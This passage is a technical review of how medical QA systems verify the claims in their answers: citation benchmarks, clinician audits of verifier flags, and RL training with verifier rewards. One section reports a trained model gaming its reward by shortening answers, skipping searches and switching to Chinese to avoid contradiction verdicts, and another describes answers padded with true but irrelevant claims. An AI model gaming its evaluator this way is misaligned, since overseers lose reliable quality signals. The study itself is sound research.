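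The automatic scores avoid the problem of unequal question sets, and they show a smaller effect. With the loop, the check raised the support rate from 93.5% to 98.2% and lowered coverage from 88.2% to 85.9%, as one would expect from a stricter filter. With a single search, support rose by 0.4 percentage points and coverage fell by 2.2 when DeepSeek-R1 was the writer, and neither changed by more than about half a point when Llama was. These comparisons are not enough to establish Arora and colleagues' conclusion that validation substantially influences citation quality. The automatic judge already accepted at least 96% of the citations in both single-search pairs, which left little room for the score to rise.

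The automatic judge's coverage scores were about ten points lower when the loop could run for up to five rounds than when it ran for one, both with and without the sentence check. The reason is unclear, and these scores are only a rough guide to coverage.

In two further Dalhousie runs, empd and expd, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answer from memory and the system then searched for papers to cite. These runs had the highest strict completeness of the team's six judged runs, at about 40%, and the lowest support rates, at 61% and 54%. The experts judged only 20 and 26 questions for them, so these results are suggestive at best, but they fit the pattern expected when a model writes the answer before the search for support.

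### Why contradicting papers are hard to find

In BioGen's other task, systems received 194 sentences from the previous year's expert-curated answers and searched for new papers that supported or contradicted each one. Experts judged 244 abstracts for ten of the questions, covering one run per team and the baseline. When partial support counted, up to 68% of a system's supporting papers were correct. For contradictions, the organisers' baseline was the best of the eight runs, with a precision of 8.3%, and it found at least one contradicting paper for 10% of sentences. GEHC's figures were 5.0% and 6.7%, and three runs found no contradicting papers.

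Systems may score low partly because there are few contradictions to find. Experts had already curated these answers, so most of the sentences are probably true. The scoring formula gives a system zero for a sentence if the experts know of no contradicting paper, even when none exists, so a perfect system might still score low.

Search is also an obstacle. Searching by meaning ranks papers by similarity, which barely separates a statement from its negation, so it cannot reliably rank the opposing paper first. Sahoo and colleagues tested several remedies on 188 claims from SciFact, 64 of which had a contradicting abstract. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each claim: 1 if the first correct result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and so on.

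| Method | Contradicting evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, no filter | 0.109 | 0.927 |
| 25 negated queries, search by meaning | 0.023 | 0.988 |
| Search by meaning, negation filter | 0.766 | 0.786 |
| Keyword search, negation filter | 0.750 | 0.810 |

The filter keeps only sentences with a phrase such as "no evidence of", and an NLI model then decides whether each one contradicts the claim. With the filter in place, search by meaning did as well as keyword search, so the filter seems to account for most of the improvement, although Sahoo and colleagues interpret the results as a failure of search by meaning. The team chose keyword search partly because it takes far less computation to run over all of PubMed.

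Checking sentence by sentence also helped the NLI model detect contradictions. When the model was given a whole abstract at once, its score for contradictions fell from 0.750 to 0.156, while its score for support rose from 0.810 to 0.915. A verifier that is good at finding support can therefore be poor at finding contradictions. The contradiction is often in a single sentence, and the rest of the abstract may agree with the claim's topic and background.

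The 25 negated queries failed partly because of how the system combined its scores. One claim was that expression of the protein ALDH1 is associated with better outcomes in breast cancer, but the abstract reported a link with poor prognosis. The NLI model gave a probability of 0.99 that the abstract contradicts the claim. In the other direction, it gave entailment a probability of 1.00. Averaging the two directions gave contradiction and entailment about 0.50 each, which hid the correct verdict of contradiction. The example also shows a limit of the negation filter, because "poor prognosis" contradicts "better outcomes" without using "no" or "not".

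Results on SciFact's 5,183 abstracts didn't hold on PubMed's millions of abstracts, where the filtered keyword system had a precision of 5% on contradictions. The measures differ, but that doesn't fully explain such a large drop. An opposing paper is easier to find in a small collection with a known contradiction for each test claim than in PubMed, where thousands of sentences unrelated to the claim also contain a negation.

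GEHC ran out of time to include the contradiction search in the system that wrote answers, so GPT-4o received only papers from the search for support. That makes a low contradict rate easy to achieve, so it is weak evidence of whether the literature agrees.

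## Clinicians' audits of claim verification

BioGen's experts judged only finished answers and their citations. Judging a verifier's decisions means checking which of the claims it flagged were really wrong. Masimov and colleagues did this for every claim that their cardiology pipeline refuted on its first check. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had people check every verdict on answers about cancer and neurology. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) had no verifier, but its 18 medical experts examined the retrieved passages as well as the answers.

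In both verifier studies, a single check missed many errors, about half or more in most of the tests. The studies differ on how often a flag is right and how much harm a wrong flag does.

### 606 flags on cardiology answers

The cardiology study has 160 questions. Sixty ask for facts such as thresholds, and 100 describe a patient, using details from 89 published cases. A practising internist reviewed all the questions and corrected 40. GPT-5.4 wrote and rewrote the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini checked them against guideline passages.

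The team compared four ways of searching the guidelines:

- *Coarse.* A whole table of recommendations is one passage.
- *Atomic.* Each recommendation is a separate passage.
- *Atomic with a guideline filter.* The search covers only the guideline that the question is about.
- *Atomic with a section filter.* The search covers only the relevant section of that guideline.

Every question went through each set-up three times, giving 1,920 final answers. Within a run, the four set-ups checked the same draft, so the verifier could flag the same claim up to 12 times. It raised 606 flags on 160 distinct claims.

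| Result of the audit | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True error: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| Follows a different version of a guideline | 37 | 8 |

Flag precision was 44.7% with the coarse set-up and 50.6% with the section filter, with the other two set-ups in between. With about 150 flags per set-up, a six-point difference could easily be chance. The section filter also relied on each question being labelled with the section it was written from, which a real system might not have. Splitting the tables into separate recommendations raised the number of true errors caught from 63 to 72 but also produced more false flags.

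These precision figures depend on what counts as an error. An outdated recommendation can mislead a clinician, and Masimov and colleagues count version mismatches as errors when they tally the final answers. Counting them here would raise overall precision from 47% to 53%. The internist reviewed only the 62 claims provisionally labelled as true errors, moving three to another class, and not the 235 flags labelled as verifier errors. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the verifier on 113 of those 235. Even if GPT-5.4 was right every time, only about 66% of the flags would be correct.

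A similar imbalance appears outside medicine. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human annotators confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from one automatic method but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. Base rates explain some of the gap.

Cardiology claims are also hard to check because most of the errors are close to the correct statement. Of the 59 true errors, 25 gave a wrong number and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Another eight gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, six applied a recommendation to the wrong population, and six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain. A verifier sensitive enough to catch a slightly wrong clinical threshold can easily reject a correct one after matching it with a passage about different patients.

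### Using the four set-ups as votes

GPT-4.1-mini gave verdicts rather than numerical support scores, but the number of set-ups that did not refute a claim can serve as a support score from 0 to 4. The most lenient threshold flags a claim only if all four set-ups refute it, and the strictest flags it if any one does. The results can be calculated from the published counts. The table's last column gives the number of extra false flags for each extra error caught, compared with the row above.

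| Set-ups that must refute the claim | Claims flagged | True errors caught | Flag precision | Error recall | False flags per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56.4% | 52.5% | 0.8 |
| At least three | 75 | 38 | 50.7% | 64.4% | 1.9 |
| At least two | 110 | 46 | 41.8% | 78.0% | 3.4 |
| At least one | 160 | 59 | 36.9% | 100% | 2.8 |

The recall of 100% is true by definition, because the audit covered only flagged claims, but the column is still useful for comparing thresholds.

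Moving from the most lenient threshold to the strictest nearly doubles the errors caught, from 31 to 59, but raises false flags from 24 to 101. If keeping a bad claim is more than about three times as harmful as losing a good one, the strictest of the four thresholds does the least harm. If it is between about two and three times as harmful, requiring three votes against a claim does the least harm. On these counts, requiring two votes is never the best choice, because claims with exactly two votes against them were no more likely to be wrong than claims with one (23% and 26%). The groups are small, so a few different labels could change this.

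Even when all the set-ups refuted a claim, they were right only 56% of the time. The set-ups searched differently but used the same verifier, so they may agree only because they share its mistakes. A set-up also counted as refuting a claim if it did so in any of the three runs, so a system would need 12 checks per question to reproduce this curve.

### Running the pipeline three times

A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the set-up. Pooling three runs of the same set-up raised this to 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of the errors that a set-up caught were caught in all three runs, and more than half were caught in just one.

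Pooling runs also adds false flags. On average, one run of one set-up raised about 50 flags, of which 24 were correct. Pooling three runs gave about 100 distinct flagged claims, of which 43 or 44 were correct. Recall nearly doubled and precision fell only slightly, from 47% to about 44%, but someone has to deal with twice as many false flags. Running the pipeline is cheap by comparison, at less than two cents per question for each run of a set-up.

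Masimov and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to randomness in the models and recommend three runs where recall matters. However, each run appears to have used a new draft. If an error was in only one of the three drafts, the verifier could not have flagged it in the other two runs. Its recall on errors that were in the drafts it checked may therefore be higher than 41%. Pooling the runs would also help a reader less, because the reader has only one answer and doesn't need to know about errors in two discarded drafts. Checking the same draft three times would show how much of the gain comes from repeating the verification.

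### Asking a second model

The team had GPT-5.4 judge 906 of the verifier's decisions again, using the same instructions and passages. The sample contained all 606 flags and 300 claims that the verifier had marked as supported. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, which indicates moderate agreement. Flags are much rarer in ordinary use than in this sample. With the pipeline's actual mix of flagged and accepted claims, agreement would be about 95%, but kappa would be only about 0.48, because the models would agree on most claims by accepting nearly everything.

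The second model could make the filter more lenient or stricter. Flagging a claim only when both models refute it would reduce the 606 flags to 383, of which 234 are true errors. Precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but 50 true errors that the first verifier caught would get through. The rule would remove between three and four false flags for every true error it lets through.

The stricter rule flags a claim when either model refutes it. GPT-5.4 refuted 11 of the 300 accepted claims. The internist, who did not know the models' verdicts, found that three of those 11 claims were wrong, compared with two of 89 other accepted claims. Disagreement between the models is therefore a good reason to send a claim to a clinician, although about three out of four such claims may be fine.

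Masimov and colleagues suggest that using both models could intercept most of the remaining errors, since GPT-5.4 refuted three of the five that the internist found and labeled another unverifiable. But the sample deliberately included every disputed claim and only some of the others, and after weighting for this, the claims that GPT-5.4 refuted accounted for only about a third of the errors among accepted claims. Flagging "unverifiable" claims too would catch more errors but add an unknown number of false flags. GPT-5.4 also wrote the drafts, so the flaw that caused an error in a draft may also keep the model from detecting it.

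Panels of different models have done better on simpler tasks. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, asked five models from different developers whether facts in summaries of cancer research matched the original abstracts. The panel's verdicts agreed best with the experts' (kappa 0.67) when a fact needed four of the five votes to pass. Agreement among the experts themselves was lower (about 0.43). The team chose the four-vote threshold using the same data, so 0.67 may be a little too high.

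In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a majority vote of several models agreed with a panel of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The models decided whether a clinical summary contained a fact clinicians had chosen in advance. Deciding whether a guideline contradicts a claim takes more judgement, because the guideline may concern different patients or use different units.

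Voting also can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger had three models label 132 citations in their HALLMARK tests. The majority was right about 97.5% of the 80 hallucinated citations but only 33% of the 52 genuine papers. Those papers were hard cases that an earlier labelling had also wrongly marked as hallucinated. In the cardiology audit, all four set-ups rejected 18 of the 75 correct claims that the verifier wrongly refuted.

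### How a wrong flag becomes a wrong claim

When the verifier refutes a claim, GPT-5.4 receives the claim, the verifier's one-sentence reason and an instruction to fix that problem and keep everything else. The paper's description of this prompt doesn't mention the guideline passage, so GPT-5.4 may have to rely on the verifier's reason.

Suppose the draft correctly says that an atrial high-rate episode, a spell of very fast beating in the heart's upper chambers, starts at 170 beats per minute. If the verifier misreads a passage and refutes the figure, GPT-5.4 is then told to correct a claim that was right. In such cases, the audit found that GPT-5.4 sometimes substituted a wrong number, sometimes used a vague phrase such as "a fast atrial rate", and sometimes left the claim unchanged, after which the verifier refuted it again.

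| What happened to the claim | True errors (59) | Verifier errors (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

One in five of the correct claims that the verifier wrongly refuted became an error. The loop fully corrected 38 distinct errors and created 15, or about two new errors for every five it fixed. Deleting claims also loses correct ones, but it doesn't replace them with false ones. Of the 18 claims that another source supported, 11 also became vaguer, although nothing in the guidelines directly contradicted them.

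The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, of which 49 were errors and 27 were correct. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%). Another 26 were original errors that the loop hadn't fixed, three followed a different guideline version, and three were new.

The 35% covers only errors that the verifier still refuted at the end. A wrong rewrite that the verifier accepted would have ended the loop and not been counted. Elsewhere, the paper reports 44 cases of harm from correction, well above the 17 counted here, so some harmful rewrites may have passed the final check. GPT-5.4, used as the second verifier, would not have flagged the original claim in 20 of those 44 cases. Requiring both models to refute a claim before rewriting it would probably prevent a good part of the harm.

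### Whether the pipeline removed nine errors in ten

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 flagged true errors to 32 final answers with a genuine error, or 1.7% of the 1,920 answers. This compares erroneous claims with answers containing them. The 32 answers contained 49 erroneous claims, so the number of erroneous claims fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49. Neither figure includes errors the verifier never flagged.

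The internist's blind review provides an estimate of those. After weighting, the five errors in 100 accepted claims correspond to an error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Applied to the 14,274 accepted claims, that is 452 errors, with a range from 95 to 963. The verifier's overall error recall would then be

$$\frac{284}{284+452}\approx 39\%,$$

or anywhere from 23% to 75% across the interval. The next table assumes that the errors in accepted claims stayed in the final answers.

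| What is compared | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged erroneous claims with final answers | 284 claims | 32 answers | 89% |
| Flagged erroneous claims only | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| Flagged claims plus projected missed errors | about 736 | about 501 | 32% |

Given the uncertainty in the projection, the last reduction could be anywhere from 19% to 62%, far below the 90% that a tenfold reduction would require. If each of the 452 projected errors were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one, so 1.7% is not a good estimate of how often a reader would encounter an error.

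The verifier was lenient. By the same estimates, about 5% of the claims were wrong before the check, and the verifier flagged about 39% of the wrong claims and only 2% of the correct ones. Deleting every flagged claim would have lowered the error rate to 3.2%.

The verifier had marked all the reviewed claims "supported", but elsewhere the paper uses "accepted" for both supported and unverifiable claims, and it doesn't specify whether the projection's total of 14,274 includes both. If the total includes unverifiable claims, the projection applies the 3.2% rate to claims that nobody sampled. If it excludes them, any errors among them are additional. If the total included every claim the verifier didn't refute, there would be fewer than eight per answer, which seems low for six or seven sentences full of thresholds and recommendations. The total may therefore cover only supported claims, in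 which case overall recall could be below 39%.

Many of the 452 errors may also be repeats of known ones. If one set-up refuted a false claim and another accepted it, the claim counts as caught in the first and missed in the second. If all 59 known errors had appeared in every draft for their questions, these repeated misses alone would total about 440. The projection therefore doesn't imply hundreds of distinct errors that the audit didn't find.

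One internist did the whole review, and two of the five errors were the same wrong threshold in different answers. Reviewers can also miss errors that nothing has flagged. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's preprint in which clinicians reading AI-written notes unaided found errors in 6.2% of them, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, but the gap is a reason to suspect that blind review undercounts errors.

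Masimov and colleagues suggest a separate check that compares the numbers and recommendation verbs in a claim with those in the guideline. They say it would have caught four of the five errors. The idea is promising because many of the errors were small changes to a number or a recommendation, but they haven't tested how many false flags it would add.

### Higher flag precision in oncology

Vladika and colleagues used a similar loop, but GPT-4o received guideline passages before it drafted the answer, and it also did the splitting, checking and rewriting. For each claim, the system fetched seven new passages, which gave better precision and recall than reusing those from the original search. The verifier had only two labels, true and false, and could use the question as evidence for details about the patient. False claims went through up to three rounds of rewriting.

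People checked every verdict on 215 answers, including those on claims the verifier had accepted, so the study can measure error recall directly instead of estimating it from a sample. The numbers of answers are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Prostate cancer | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Error recall | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
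| Flag precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 10 | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| Answers made worse | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The prostate cancer set is the least reliable evidence because the team used it to refine the prompts. On the other three sets, the verifier missed about half the errors, which is close to the rough cardiology estimate. But its flags were correct much more often than in cardiology.

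The share of errors in the drafts explains some of that gap. About 8% of the prostate claims were wrong, compared with perhaps 5% in cardiology. If only 5% of the prostate claims had been wrong, the same verifier's precision on them would have been about 51%, no better than the cardiology pipeline's. The other three sets had much lower false-flag rates, so the share of errors can't explain their results. The cancer study also used a larger verifier, and its reviewers could count missing information or context as an error, which makes more flags correct.

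The benefit was greatest in the tumour board cases, which involved real patients whose treatment a team of specialists had discussed. Half of those answers improved and three got worse. One medically trained scientist judged them under a physician's supervision, whereas four physicians independently judged the mixed cancer set, with a fifth breaking ties. The tumour board figures also depend on how people judged the answers. In Vladika and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which describes the same 40 cases and 519 claims, flag precision was 97% rather than 85%, and 40% of answers improved rather than 50%.

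### Accepting false flags in the hope that rewriting is safe

While tuning the verifier, Vladika and colleagues found that the number of worked examples in the prompt had an effect like that of a threshold. Flag precision was 95% and error recall 44% with no examples, 71% and 62% with one, and 61% and 78% with four. Combining the model's verdicts from several runs on each claim slightly raised F1 but lowered recall, so they left that step out. In cardiology, pooling three runs raised recall because one refutation was enough to count.

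They chose four examples because they wanted to catch as many errors as possible and expected the rewriting step to dismiss false flags. This mostly worked for GPT-4o. In three of the four sets, none of the wrongly flagged claims became false. In the tumour board cases, 17% did, which probably means one claim in six. In the preprint, this figure was zero.

The assumption was less safe with other models. On the prostate questions, wrongly flagged claims became false 30% of the time with Gemma 3 27B, 44% with MedGemma 27B and 50% with Llama 3 70B. Each model wrongly flagged only 2% or 3% of its claims, so these percentages are probably based on about ten claims each. Still, they match the cardiology audit's finding that a false flag can do real damage. A team that uses a strict threshold should test what its rewriting model does with correct claims, because the harm depends on that model as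 well as on the verifier.

Rewriting preserved most of the content. With GPT-4.1 as an automatic judge, GPT-4o's completeness score went from 93 before the check to 92 after it, and MedGemma's rose from 81 to 86. GPT-4o's correctness score from the same judge stayed at 66, although the human reviewer found that ten of the 50 answers improved and four got worse. Either the improvements were too small to affect the score, or the judge failed to detect them.

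Some of the benefit may come from revising the answer at all, rather than from checking its claims. On AMEGA, an automatically scored test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, claim checking raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points. A simpler method called Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, raised the score by 2.9 points. The two methods did not differ significantly on three recent Gemini models, and claim checking was significantly better on two smaller open models. AMEGA scores answers against a list of criteria, so a method that adds missing advice may score well without removing errors. Even so, a team using a strong model should test Self-Refine as a control before crediting the verifier with an improvement. Claim checking uses about ten times as many tokens as drafting the answer, but it gives the reader a source for each claim.

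### When the retrieved passages are the problem

The two verifier studies searched small collections of relevant guidelines. Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested a more typical search over PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a medical reference. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams, each with and without 16 retrieved passages. Experts made 80,502 annotations, covering the passages, the citations and the individual statements in the answers.

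Only 22% of the passages were relevant, meaning that they at least partly supported a statement that a good answer had to contain. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported 33% of the necessary statements (40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam questions). A verifier that required support from these passages would therefore reject about two thirds of the necessary statements, even in a perfect answer.

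Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by less than two percentage points for each model. With retrieval, Llama's answers covered 5.4 points less of the necessary content, and GPT-4o's covered 0.4 points less. Most of these changes are small, and two experts judging the same statements agreed only moderately on factuality (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.51). Both models are also old. The results are better evidence that poor passages cancel the benefit of retrieval than that retrieval is generally harmful.

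Completeness depended on whether the search found supporting passages. When the models cited a retrieved passage that supported a necessary statement, coverage of such statements rose from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. When no passage supported the statement, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, as it left out content that it had included when answering from memory.

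The experts' labels also show that statements with irrelevant citations were usually true. GPT-4o cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, yet 95.2% of the statements citing irrelevant passages were true, compared with 97.1% of those citing relevant ones. Deleting every statement with an irrelevant citation would therefore remove about 20 true statements for each false one. For Llama, 85.5% of the statements with irrelevant citations were true, so deleting them would remove about six true statements for each false one. Some of these passages may have supported the sentence that cited them, since "irrelevant" meant only that they supported none of the necessary statements.

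A claim can also be wrong because the model follows a passage too closely. GPT-4o, answering from memory, correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal for the case. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that didn't apply. A verifier comparing the claim with the same passage would probably mark it as supported, even at a strict threshold.

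Kim, Sohn and colleagues tried two remedies that act before the final answer is written. One uses the model's first answer as a new search query, and the other removes irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' labels. The filter identified relevant passages with 59% precision and 66% recall. GPT-4o without that training was more precise, at 70%, but found only 32% of the relevant passages.

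Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8% with both remedies at the best setting, which used 32 passages. Plain retrieval with 32 passages reached 62.0%, so the remedies added 2.8 points. They helped more on MedQA, where plain retrieval with 16 passages scored 66.0% and the combination scored 76.2%. GPT-4o improved on the two hardest exams but not on the three where it already scored well.

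## Training the answering model on the verifier's verdicts

A verifier can also help train the model that writes the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward includes the verifier's verdicts, the model should learn to write claims that the verifier accepts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical verifier that contributes to the reward, helps select training data and checks finished answers. The systems below train the answering model, whereas MedTrust-RAG's preference training improved its verifier.

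Most of them use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with those of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the verifier gives every answer the same verdict, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts.

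The team behind MedRAGChecker, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a model that can search medical literature and call a verifier as it works. The reward is

$$R=r\,(1+\varphi)+P,\qquad \varphi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,p_k.$$

Here $r$ measures correctness, $K$ is the number of claims, and $p_k$ is the verifier's confidence in its verdict on claim $k$. The value of $s_k$ is +1 for an entailed claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. The format penalty $P$ is −0.5 if the answer lacks the required tags, −0.3 if it is shorter than 50 characters, and zero otherwise. Since $\varphi$ is between −1 and 1, full support doubles the reward for a correct answer. Support adds nothing to the reward for a wrong answer with $r=0$.

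Suppose $r$ is 0.4 and the answer has three entailed claims, each with confidence 0.9, and one neutral claim. The average verdict is 0.675 and the reward is 0.67. Dropping the neutral claim raises the reward to 0.76. Dropping two of the entailed claims as well leaves the reward at 0.76, provided $r$ doesn't change. Any claim with an expected verdict below the average of the others lowers $\varphi$, so the reward acts like a threshold that gets stricter as the rest of the answer improves.

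The correctness term does little to prevent this. Exact match with the reference answer has 58% of the weight in $r$, word overlap has 25%, and a format score that reaches its maximum at 80 characters has 17%. A free-text answer almost never matches its reference exactly. With a word overlap of 0.2, which is typical of this study, $r$ would be about 0.22, and 0.17 of that would come from the format score.

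### Four verifiers and the models they trained

Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,513 questions with each of four verifiers in turn, and tested the resulting models on 1,479 others. BERTScore measures how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference answer.

| Verifier used in training | Claims supported | BERTScore | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.538 | 0.191 |
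| Meditron-3-8B, log-probability scoring | 0% by its own verdicts, 80.1% by GPT-4o-mini's | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Small medical NLI classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits, Meditron scores | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o-mini does both | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

Log-probability scoring compares the probabilities a language model assigns to each label as the next piece of text. Meditron labeled over 97% of claims neutral this way, so $\varphi$ was close to zero for every answer and the verdicts had no effect on training. Much of the problem was that the verifier received too little evidence. Raising the evidence limit from 256 to 768 tokens increased its support rate from 0% to 35.7%.

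The model trained with this useless signal scored 0.599, almost the same as the best model's 0.600. Most of the improvement over the untrained model must therefore have come from something other than the verdicts. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the verification loop, which taught the model to produce complete, properly formatted answers.

The gap between the classifier (0.600) and GPT-4o-mini (0.591) is also too small to show which verifier trains the better model, and the team ran each training configuration only once. In a separate test, they kept the verification loop but removed the verdicts from the reward, and BERTScore was 0.576. That reward is nearly equivalent to one in which every verdict is neutral, yet the scores from the two rewards differ by 0.023, more than twice the gap between the classifier and GPT-4o-mini. When a controller limited searches according to each question's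 difficulty, the models trained with Meditron, the classifier and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.605, 0.605 and 0.601. Ji and colleagues accept that the original gap could be noise but still treat the ranking as robust, which seems too confident.

BERTScore is a poor measure of medical quality because a wrong dose or a missing contraindication changes only a few words and may barely affect the score. The study had no human ratings and didn't count the necessary facts in each answer, so it didn't measure completeness.

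The support rates are also hard to compare. According to the paper's limitations section, they come from GPT-4o-mini, but the 0% figure comes from Meditron judging its own model's answers. If the other rates also came from each model's own verifier, the difference between 54.0% and 86.1% would partly reflect how readily each verifier approves a claim. The GPT-4o-mini prompt also discouraged neutral verdicts.

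### How the model learned to please GPT-4o-mini

The changes in behaviour are clearer than the changes in quality. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. The team then tried a series of fixes:

1. A format penalty brought the length back to 216 characters, but the model then answered 98% of questions without searching.
2. A bonus for searching raised the search rate to 96.6%, and the length fell to 141 characters.
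3. Limits on searches and turns led to 64.4% of answers being in Chinese, apparently because the verifier's English prompt was less likely to find contradictions in them.
4. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

The support rate alone doesn't predict which shortcuts a model will learn, although Ji and colleagues conclude that a strongly approving verifier causes these shortcuts and a moderate one avoids them. In their results, the small classifier approved 85.3% of claims when used to train another model, Qwen3-4B, yet that model kept its format and didn't collapse in the same way. Conversely, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with the classifier made no searches on an additional set of 85 questions.

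### Raising the support rate by writing less

Rewarding the model for supported claims teaches it not to write the doubtful ones that a strict filter would delete. Both methods can raise the support rate while making answers less complete. The omissions are harder to see after training because there are no flagged claims to count or restore. An operator would have to compare the answers with the earlier model's or with a list of necessary facts.

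In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on general questions by rewarding Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. The supported share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact match, which checks whether the expected short answers appear in the text, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The share of words copied verbatim from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. A penalty for copying reduced the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

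Their remedy gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the passages support. It compares sentences with one another instead of whole answers, so an unsupported sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%. So rewarding support doesn't have to shorten answers, but a medical system would still have to check that the extra sentences contain what the patient needs.

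A model can also take the opposite shortcut and pad its answers to raise its reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that one factuality reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), answers from models trained without a relevance term in the reward won as few as 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's answers, partly because they had added true but general statements. Adding a relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Rewarding coverage alone also has a weakness, because an answer can cover everything required and still contain a lot of poor content (*Eat Your Precision*, 2026).

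### Baichuan-M3's fact-aware training

The Chinese company Baichuan tried to prevent both shortcuts in a medical model with 235 billion parameters, described in *Baichuan-M3* (2026). During training, a model with 8 billion parameters splits each answer into claims. A search agent looks for evidence in authoritative medical sources, such as clinical guidelines, until it can label each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The smaller model finds only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, so more than a quarter of them may go unchecked.

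Checking thousands of claims at every training step would be too slow, so the system keeps a cache of earlier verdicts. It first looks for an identical claim and then for one with nearly the same meaning. The share of claims found in the cache rose from below 40% to about 80% during training, and the cache cut external searches by about 85%. However, the second search can treat two claims with different doses as equivalent. The team relies on a later step to reduce such errors, but that step also groups claims by similarity and could make the same mistake.

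The reward combines a task score between 0 and 1, based on a list of criteria for a good answer, with a penalty for bad claims:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,B.$$

$B$ is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. Near-duplicate claims count once, so the model can't dilute an error by repeating true statements. Adding different true statements could still dilute it, because a claim's weight depends on how closely it resembles some sentence in the answer, and each added claim resembles the sentence it came from. The factor $\lambda$ is almost zero for task scores below 0.75 and almost one above 0.95. The penalty is therefore small for weak answers, which lets the model learn to give useful advice before it is penalized heavily for individual claims.

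This gate can also give a higher reward to the worse of two answers. Suppose both have $B=0.2$. The answer with a task score of 0.80 has a $\lambda$ of about 0.08 and a reward of 0.78, while the answer with a task score of 0.90 has a $\lambda$ of about 0.92 and a reward of 0.72. Whenever $B$ exceeds 0.08, raising the task score lowers the reward over some range of scores.

Fact-aware training reduced the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a smaller comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by a similar amount but lowered the HealthBench score sharply, so the gate and the weighting seem to help overall. The claim rates come from a stricter version of the same checking pipeline, which uses GPT-5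 to split answers into claims and has no cache. The team doesn't report how often clinicians agreed with the pipeline's verdicts.

The team also tested the model's internal knowledge and compared the results with its statements. They conclude that training added little new knowledge and mainly taught the model to stay within what it already knew. If so, the model has learned something like its own threshold for making a claim.

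### Whether other medical systems measured completeness

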